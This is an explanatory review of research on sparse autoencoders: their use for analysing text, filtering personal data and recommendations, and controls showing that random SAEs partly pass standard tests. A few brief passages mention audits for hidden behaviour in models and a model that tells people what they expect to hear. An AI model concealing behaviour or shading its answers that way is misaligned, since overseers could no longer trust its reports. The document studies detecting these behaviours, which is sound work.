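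Other researchers have adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) anyway. A presentation at the NBER, an American economics research organisation, lists them among the tools that could help economists find hypotheses. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE latents with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for verbal habits that distinguish machine-written text and builds classifiers from them.

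### Comparing and debugging text collections

Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, two of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's March post, later supervised a project that uses SAEs to analyse data. In the resulting paper, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, and record each latent's highest value in the text. These values work like a long list of tags. The text can come from any source, including a model whose activations are inaccessible. Google DeepMind's discovery of the question-mark latent was an early example of the same idea.

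The researchers compare two collections by counting how often each latent is active in each and looking at the largest differences. They used this method to find how Grok-4's answers differ from those of nine other chatbots. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question about 20 percentage points more often, according to a language model that checked every answer.

The alternative, having a language model read pairs of answers, list the differences and summarise them, cost two to eight times as much. The SAE's hypotheses also showed larger differences in frequency on average, but that measure favours the SAE method because it ranks latents by their difference in frequency. A larger share of the SAE's hypotheses passed the check when the comparison involved many chatbots. In simpler comparisons, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, the two methods had similar pass rates.

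Jiang and colleagues also look for properties that appear together unexpectedly. They score each pair of latents by

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁ × p₂)) / (−log p₁₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts on which each latent is active, and p₁₂ is the share on which both are. NPMI stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. It is 0 if the latents are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. If two latents are each active on 10 of 1,000 texts and share five of them, the score is 0.74. The researchers then drop pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet".

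In one test of an SAE method, researchers hid ten invented texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE method found these pairs of traits. A language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

The most useful result came from the training data for Tulu-3, an open chatbot. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the answers, because many of the sample solutions included the words "I hope it is correct". The model that wrote those solutions had been told to use that phrase. Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase too. It was especially likely to do so for problems with several parts and a named character, even in some programming questions. The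 language-model baseline missed the pattern. Counting repeated phrases in the answers might have found the phrase just as easily, but would not have linked it to the kind of prompt.

The results for sorting and searching text are more mixed. When Jiang and colleagues restricted the SAE to latents about reasoning, it grouped solutions to school maths problems by how they were written, while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject. But the SAE's groups were less distinct. Given only a description of each group, a language model assigned 55–75% of the texts to the right SAE group. For the three groups from ordinary embeddings, the figures were 94%, 98% and 42%.

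To test search, the researchers wrote queries about properties such as tone or formatting and ran them on six collections of 10,000 texts. The SAE generally matched or beat the baselines, which included ordinary embeddings with queries expanded by a language model. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating itself. The SAE worked best on chatbot text similar to its training data. Combining it with the strongest baseline worked better than using either alone, which suggests that each finds texts the other misses. Ordinary embeddings still take less compute.

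### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented use of an SAE in a product comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter for personal data (names, addresses, phone numbers and emails) in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. This is the work by Nguyen and colleagues that didn't fit Google DeepMind's view of SAEs.

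Rakuten didn't want to train on its users' personal data, so Goodfire trained the personal-data filter on invented messages in English and Japanese. The filter runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 32,768 latents, and a classifier then labels every token. Goodfire also trained similar classifiers on the raw activations, including attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. The SAE classifier found a larger share of the personal data in real messages than any of these did.

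A team without an SAE would probably have fine-tuned a small language model for the job. Goodfire tried this with DeBERTa, a model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. DeBERTa did as well as the SAE classifier when a detection had to match the right words exactly, and better when it only had to cover half of them. The test supports using the SAE over other probes, but gives little reason to prefer it to fine-tuning.

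Goodfire argues that a fine-tuned model is harder to extend than a set of probes, since adding a new kind of data means retraining the model or running another one. With probes, one pass through Llama can serve many detectors. Probes on raw activations have the same advantage. They also share the reported saving of 10 to 500 times over asking a large language model to check each message, because that saving comes from using a small model and has little to do with the SAE.

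The SAE had no lead over raw activations on English-only data, which is also the setting closest to the benchmarks in which SAEs had lost. Goodfire suggests several reasons for its different result, including the large gap between invented and real messages, the use of Japanese, and the need to label single tokens instead of whole prompts. Its SAE also had fewer latents than most, relative to the size of the activation. Any of these explanations could be right, but outsiders can't test them on the same data because the real messages are private.

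Goodfire's staff seem to be more cautious about SAEs in general. According to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two of them, classifiers on latents sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations, for example on personal data. Rakuten did deploy the SAE version, and Goodfire believes this was the first time a business used SAEs to filter a language model's inputs or outputs.

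### Recommendations and forecasts

A recommendation system turns a user's history into a vector and uses it to score films, songs or products. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on these internal vectors and named the latents from the titles and categories of the items involved. Later work used the latents to steer recommendations. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) does this by raising a latent, which changes the user's vector and therefore the list of recommendations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) steers systems that take the order of a user's choices into account, and reports that steering works reliably.

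A company that wants to recommend more comedies can already raise the score of everything tagged as comedy. Evidence that latents match known properties of the items, and that steering changes the list as intended, doesn't show that an SAE does this better. An SAE could help more with tastes that nobody has tagged, but the latents for those tastes are also the hardest to name and check.

Work on forecasting is newer still. Researchers usually explain a forecast by measuring which past values influenced it most, or by changing those values and seeing how the forecast changes. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applied SAEs to Chronos-T5, a general-purpose forecasting model, and reports finding no earlier attempt on a model of that kind. By October, *TSAE* (2026) had proposed a different design, arguing that standard SAEs ignore the structure of a time series. It also argues that researchers need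 to test whether a latent affects the forecast.

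## Could random latents pass the same tests?

In every field that uses SAEs, much of the evidence for them is that people can name the latents and that the names match known concepts. But a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will match some concepts by chance. About half of one gene-activity model's latents matched a biological database, and co-expression alone might explain most of those matches. To check how strong this evidence is, several groups have run the usual tests on SAEs or networks with partly or wholly random weights.

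### Recovering known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran the most direct check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They began with artificial data built from known directions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions, at varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the data, and measured how closely each true direction aligned with its nearest latent.

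When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. (BatchTopK keeps the highest values across a batch of activations instead of within each one.) Real concepts are not equally common, so the researchers also varied how often each direction appeared, from one in 16 activations to one in 316,000. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, missing the rare ones.

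These percentages are less worrying for anyone who mainly wants to describe typical inputs. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but with its range of frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The percentages are more worrying for a safety researcher looking for a rare and dangerous concept, because explained variance can be high even when the latent for that concept is missing.

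The artificial data can't show how much SAEs miss in real models, because its directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding realistic correlations would only make the task harder. The ranking of SAE types also depends on the set-up. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test with 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions. With roughly 9,000 equally common directions, a ReLU SAE's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the true directions, compared with 0.23 for a TopK SAE's.

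### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Nobody knows the true concepts in these activations, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of partly random SAE. The first had random, fixed decoder directions and a normally trained encoder. The second had random, fixed encoder weights, but its decoder and the activation threshold for each latent were trained. The third had decoder directions that started out random and were trained only within a limit: each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

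Besides explained variance and auto-interpretation, the tests included sparse probing and causal editing. In causal editing, researchers might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's answer for Paris's country changes to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

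According to the paper's summary, the partly random SAEs "match" the trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the last two scores come from different baselines. The table gives the averages for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
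|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Decoder frozen, directions drawn to resemble real activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing and auto-interpretation depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so a good score on these two tests doesn't show that random latents can pass them. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the proper comparison. In sparse probing with one latent, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Random latents can therefore partly succeed on these tests, especially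 when researchers pick the best of 73,728 for each concept, but they do clearly worse than trained ones.

The fully frozen decoder scored 0.56 on causal editing, only slightly better than making no change at all. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would leave every other fact intact. The results for Llama 3 8B confirm that an SAE can score near 0.5 without working. One frozen SAE failed completely there, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527, so the editing test could hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one at that layer.

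#### How random is a nearly frozen decoder?

The baseline that equalled the trained SAE on editing was the one with a nearly frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues treat its directions as close to random, but simple geometry, which is not in the paper, suggests that they can contain a lot of learning. A direction of length 1 whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 also has a part at right angles to that starting point, of length

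√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

Training can point this part in any direction. If it points at a concept, the latent's cosine with that concept is about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given concept.

In a different calculation, the paper puts the chance that any latent in this baseline points exactly at a given concept at less than one in 10³¹⁵. That is correct, but a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a concept to be useful for detecting or editing it.

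A further experiment supports the geometric argument. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the learned part shrank to at most 0.31, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Freezing the directions completely lowered the score to 0.56, so the small movement still allowed at 0.95 accounted for most of the gap between 0.56 and 0.73. This weakens the researchers' conclusion, based on the small drop at 0.95, that the test is insensitive to what the SAE has learned.

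The researchers had a good reason to try this baseline. In one ordinary SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they started. An SAE can evidently become good at reconstruction before its directions have moved far.

Across all the layers, models and SAE types with repeated runs, the trained SAE was significantly better than the random one in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. These results support the paper's more careful conclusion that a respectable score on the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's concepts, but they don't support the claim that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging the method itself.

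They also examined vision SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on four layers of CLIP. They made copies with random weights and compared the images that activated rarely active latents in each version. Some trained latents at two of the layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at the other two were ambiguous. The researchers judged the images by eye and gave no scores, so the result is a reason to run the comparison properly but doesn't show that vision SAEs fail it.

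### Training SAEs on random networks

Another check randomises the model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the models' weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

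A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether tokens marked in passages of text fitted the descriptions. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at most layers, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

One likely reason is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to extract. Most words are rare, and a random network still produces a similar activation each time the same word appears. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "serendipitous" that a language model will describe accurately, even if the network itself has learned nothing.

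Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. It is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and 2 bits if it is equally active on four. Latents became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract concepts, but this didn't happen in random networks. SAEs on trained models therefore captured something that SAEs on random networks didn't, but auto-interpretation scores didn't reflect the difference.

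Random networks don't pass every test. In the smallest Pythia models, they had noticeably lower interpretability scores than trained networks, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between the two in their one-layer model. An SAE on a chess-playing model also found far more meaningful structure after training than before. In biology, Simon and Zou's latents stopped matching the protein database when they shuffled ESM-2's weights. Protein labels are probably harder for a random network to match because of what they require. A latent can match "the word 'stop'" by tracking one token, but there are only 20 standard amino acids, and none of them marks a binding site by itself. Matches in protein models are therefore better evidence of learning than many latent labels in language models.

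### Different runs, different latents

If an SAE found the concepts a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same data should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched each latent to a counterpart in the other SAE twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matches gave the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

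The two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. The two trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of about 131,000. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

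Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside non-English words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but each run missed some latents that people could easily interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

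This limits what researchers can infer from a single run. If a latent tracks Supreme Court citations on new text, the pattern is in the activations whether or not another SAE has a latent for it. But researchers can't conclude from one SAE that the model uses this concept instead of some other combination. Training SAEs from the same seed can also make results look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, which probably helped other researchers find matching latents in neighbouring layers.

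A milder interpretation of the disagreement is that two SAEs might cover the same small region of the activation space with different sets of directions, just as one map could use north and east as its axes and another could use north-east and north-west. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) paired each latent with its nearest neighbour in another SAE. According to the summary in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and fell into groups that covered the same subspaces each time. If so, groups of latents may be more trustworthy than the single latents that researchers usually name and steer.

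#### Absorption and the search for basic units

Absorption causes a different problem for naming latents, because a latent's top examples don't show the cases where a narrower latent activates instead. Finding those cases requires collecting examples of the named concept independently and checking which ones the latent misses.

Latents also tend to split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow, and an SAE trained on another SAE's directions can break its latents down further. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites work that matched latents across dictionaries of different sizes and found no canonical units, meaning no basic set that all the SAEs shared. These results show that making an SAE larger is not a dependable way to reach the ideal list that Bricken and colleagues had conjectured, though they don't rule out that such a list exists.

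### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Researchers could live with imperfect SAEs if their tests showed which ones were better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in SAEBench, the collection that had already shown that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's own random choices, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different:

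smallest reliable difference = 3.93 × standard deviation

The factor 3.93 gives 95% confidence with five runs. On one of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, this produced the following thresholds.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
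| Probe on one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The fourth row matters for the frozen SAEs because Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of sparse probing. Their best frozen baseline scored only 0.029 below the trained SAE, which is less than the 0.035 needed to tell two single runs apart, so the near-tie is partly a result of an imprecise test. The most precise version uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

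Two of the measures had worse problems than noise. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one category and checks whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for others. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents behind an unwanted cue, such as gender in a profession classifier. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs trained, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

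The remaining tests could distinguish very different SAEs, but not similar ones. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different design came out best for each seed. Many papers that propose a new SAE design rely on differences of about this size, so some of the improvements they report may be luck.

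Ghosh and colleagues found in October 2026 that SAEs can get similar benchmark scores while containing different latents. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Many benchmark scores came close to those of the full-data SAE with a small fraction of the data, but the latents needed much more data to settle. The table gives the share of latents that had a close match in the full-data SAE, by the same standard that Paulo and Belrose used.

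| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction already gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but few of those pairs pointed in nearly the same direction. Loosely matched latents can respond to unrelated content. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, the 5-million-token latent responded to medical topics and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. The main comparison doesn't include a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from another seed, so it is unclear how closely two fully trained SAEs would agree.

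### Does a named latent behave consistently?

If a latent's name describes a meaning, the latent should stay active when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Common latents nearly always stayed active. Rarely active latents did so 65% of the time with k = 32, 59% with k = 64 and 50% with k = 128, even though reconstruction improved as k grew.

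The cause is the TopK cut-off, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents. If k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3.1 and 3.0, a small change in wording can lift the third latent above the second, which then switches off. The latents closest to the cut-off disappeared in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some of these changes are correct, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when the word is removed. But a rare latent that looks coherent in its top examples may still detect that meaning unreliably. Huang and colleagues raised the stability of rare latents by almost nine percentage points by adding a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their competitors when the wording changes.

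A latent's effects can also vary between prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many prompts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents related to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as one would expect, since the word to copy is different each time. A latent can therefore be well named and influence the model but still be unreliable for steering it.

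### Sparse coding as an alternative

Choi and colleagues, from the group that built ConceptScope, think the encoder causes some of the instability. An ordinary encoder computes all the latent values in one quick calculation, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those imperfect values. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), replaces the encoder with sparse coding, a much older technique. For each activation, it searches for the sparse set of values that best rebuilds the activation with the current dictionary.

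The search uses an L1 penalty to select the latents. ConSDL then recalculates their values without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. Another training term pushes apart latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

ConSDL recovered almost all the true directions in 16 artificial datasets, including ones on which ordinary SAEs did badly. The researchers then trained it three times each on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Averaged across models and settings, matched latents from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and an activity correlation of 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six types of SAE, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. Most of ConSDL's improvement over the best SAEs was therefore in how well runs agreed on when latents are active, rather than on their directions.

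In vision, ConSDL also divided concepts more finely. With 12,288 latents on CLIP, about 9,000 were consistent between runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. The ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles and related objects, while ConSDL had separate ones for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. But ConSDL was not clearly better at detecting labelled concepts. On six image collections, a probe on one CLIP latent scored 0.52 with ConSDL and 0.49 with the best SAE. With five latents, ConSDL scored 0.55 and the best SAE 0.57. On DINOv2, at least one SAE did better than ConSDL in both tests.

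Latents can also be consistent between runs without being correct. Singular value decomposition gives nearly the same axes every time on the same data, and few people would claim that those axes are the model's concepts. In the artificial datasets, the methods that agreed most between runs also recovered the true directions best, but nobody can check that on a real model. Duplicate latents can inflate the measure of consistency. A simpler version of ConSDL, with more than 9,000 duplicate latents, had a cosine of 0.84 between runs on CLIP, compared with 0.78 for the full version. Choi and colleagues report both figures and say that their method takes more compute to train and that they have tested it only on small models.

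### Controls for a study in any field

These results suggest controls that would apply equally to language, image and protein models. The controls a study needs depend on its claims.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The model learned this concept | Train the same SAE on a copy of the model with random or shuffled weights |
| Training the SAE found the concept | Train SAEs with a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder, and report each measure separately |
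| The latents match more concepts than chance would allow | Give the same number of random directions, or of units from a simpler method, the same chance to match |
| The name is right | Collect examples of the concept without using the latent, then count misses as well as false alarms, and include paraphrases or edited images |
| The latent is a stable unit | Train from several seeds and report the share of latents that return |
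| Changing the latent changes the model's behaviour | Change random latents by the same amount, and repeat the test in many contexts |
| The SAE was needed | Give a linear probe, a difference in means or a clustering method the same data |

A study that only reads latents needs the frozen encoder as its control, not the frozen decoder. Researchers who match latents across seeds should also check that the matched latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many pairs have the same effect on the model's output when removed, alongside how many have high cosine similarity. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a result from one layer may not hold at another.

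A small study could run most of these controls. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single high-end processor, so three frozen baselines would add about a day and a half. Repeating everything for a collection the size of Gemma Scope 2 would take far too much compute, but its makers could run the controls on a few layers and publish the results with the SAEs.

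## Why did the fields diverge?

The fields diverged mainly because they needed different things from SAEs. Google DeepMind's team had hoped for a clean and complete account of what a language model represents, while most adopters needed only a few latents that pointed to something they could check by other means. Many adopters also never compared SAEs with linear probes, the test whose results had disappointed the safety researchers. Publication dates and deadlines explain less of the divergence, and the idea that safety researchers are more self-critical is mostly conjecture.

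The split is also smaller than it appears, because the DeepMind team cut back on improving SAEs but kept using them, and many adopters had only ever used them. Vision researchers, however, kept designing new types.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues give the most developed explanation in *Position* (2026), the conference version of a paper they first circulated in 2025. They sort uses of SAEs by whether the researcher has already chosen a concept. Someone who wants to detect texts about dogs or make a chatbot flatter users less has already chosen one, while someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline is still looking for one. SAEs had done worse than simpler methods at detecting, steering towards and removing concepts chosen in advance, but had done well when researchers used them to find concepts.

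An unknown concept in this sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

Their other main example is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which used transcoders. A model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before it started the next line, latents were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A probe could have tested for this, but only if someone had already thought to look for "rabbit".

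The argument is most persuasive about errors. If a latent for surprise misses 40% of surprising headlines, a detector built on that latent misses them too. A social scientist can instead take the description "expresses surprise", have a language model mark every headline that fits, and test whether the marked headlines get more clicks. The latent's mistakes don't affect the result because the test doesn't use the latent. Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable latents do direct harm in detection and steering, where nothing replaces them.

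This explains why absorption and unstable latents worried safety researchers more than social scientists. Those faults still affect discovery, because checking a hypothesis removes false leads but can't recover a concept for which the SAE had no latent. A missed concept matters less to social scientists, who can still use the other good hypotheses they find, than to safety researchers, who may have missed the only danger that mattered.

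### Successes with known concepts

Removing styles and objects from image generators is a hard case for the distinction between working with known concepts and discovering unknown ones. The user names the concept at the start, yet Cywiński and Deja's SAE beat nine other methods at removing styles. Peng and colleagues accept this as a positive result, along with Arad and colleagues' steering and the personal-data filter at Rakuten. They say they meant to show only that failure with known concepts need not discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery, and never meant to rule out success with known concepts. That advice is reasonable, but allowing for such successes makes the distinction a weaker explanation of where SAEs work.

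Lowering a latent often damaged the picture, so Cassano's 2026 study used latents only to find the patches that contained the unwanted object. It then replaced each patch's activation with that of a random patch from elsewhere in the same picture, so every activation was still one the generator had produced. The method averaged up to 95.33% on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, an improvement of 3.82% over the best earlier SAE method for objects. It also didn't require searching for the right steering strength for each concept.

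The result counts against using SAEs for control but supports using them as detectors, even though the user chose the concept in advance. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* instead attributes much of the collateral damage to latents that several concepts share, and reports better results after training the SAE to keep concepts apart. If that holds up, researchers could fix some of the trouble with steering by changing how they train SAEs.

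Much of the adopters' other work also starts with a target chosen in advance. Biologists used latents to predict enzyme classes and to estimate how well altered proteins work. Vision researchers measured how well latents matched labelled objects. If SAEs were useful only for discovery, much of this effort would have been misplaced, so Peng and colleagues' distinction can't be the main reason these fields adopted SAEs.

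Marks suggested a category between the two, in which researchers know exactly which concept concerns them but have no examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes is correct or what it expects them to believe is correct. In ordinary training data the two answers usually coincide, so a probe can't learn the difference. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to cases like this one. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into making the data as into interpretability.

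Several of the exceptions involve scarce labels. Rakuten could not train on real personal data, and protein engineers may have only a few dozen measurements. But Kantamneni and colleagues cut their training sets to as few as two examples and still found no benefit from SAEs on average. Scarce labels may be necessary for an SAE to beat a probe on a known concept, but they are not sufficient.

### Rival ways to discover things

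The distinction also depends on SAEs being better than other methods at discovery, and the evidence for that is mixed. In AuditBench, where an investigator had to uncover hidden behaviour in a model, several tools that did not use activations did better than SAEs.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences in behaviour between two models. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had worked on DeepMind's March post, also worked on this paper. The researchers collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had each group summarised. In the other, adapted from Jiang and colleagues, they ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents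 that were active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

Earlier work had scored such hypotheses by how much more often a behaviour appeared in one model, and this mixes up two things. Suppose one hypothesis applies to 10% of the pairs and always picks the right model. Another applies to every pair but picks the right model only 55% of the time. Both give a difference of 10 percentage points, although the first describes a reliable difference and the second is close to guessing. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported two figures for 500 new prompts:

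frequency = pairs to which the hypothesis applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it names the right model / pairs to which it applies

The two methods scored about equally on both figures and on ratings of how interesting their hypotheses were. The language-model method gave more general descriptions. It described the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw tables. Both had detected the same real change, since a direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

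They also tested a model that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. In a third test, a model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, because the model's answers hardly ever revealed it. An SAE applied to that model's own activations might have detected it, but the SAE method used here ran the answers through a different model and analyzed that model's activations.

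Kempf and colleagues compared two models at a time, so their findings don't quite contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, whose SAE had an advantage only when they compared many. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language-model methods lose information when they summarise or cluster many differences.

*Retrieval is Enough* reports a more decisive loss for SAEs. Its method, HARP, is a language-model agent that uses tools and needs no training of its own. On 200 congressional bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages, HARP found more of each text's main concepts than an SAE or an activation oracle did, and the concepts it listed mattered more to the text. The SAE's descriptions were often vague. The texts came from collections that Movva and colleagues had used, but HARP's task was easier for a language model because it involved reading only one text at a time. Their task was to find which of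 thousands of properties predict an outcome across 114,000 speeches, which requires reading every speech or having a way to narrow the search with less computation.

An SAE seems most useful for discovery when a collection of text is large and language models are too expensive to run on all of it. This suits social science better than a safety audit, because an auditor can spend heavily on one important model and can ask it questions.

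### What counts as a useful finding

The fields diverged more because researchers hoped for different things than because their tasks differed. By December 2025, Google DeepMind saw no sign that the reconstruction error was going away. Larger SAEs kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so some of the error was meaningful. For anyone who wanted a complete list of a model's concepts, this nearly amounted to a failure of the whole plan.

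Safety researchers divided along these lines too. Marks associates the ambitious hope with "enumerative safety", the plan to make a model safe by accounting for everything it computes. He thought people who had counted on that plan should feel let down. He had never been sure that exhaustive accounts were much more valuable than approximate ones, and reasoned that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague version should already be useful. He had treated SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering with some connection to the model's workings, so he had fewer hopes to give up.

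Marks and the DeepMind team worked in the same field and had seen the same experiments. Their disagreement is therefore better evidence that researchers' hopes mattered than a comparison between safety researchers and biologists, who differ in many other ways.

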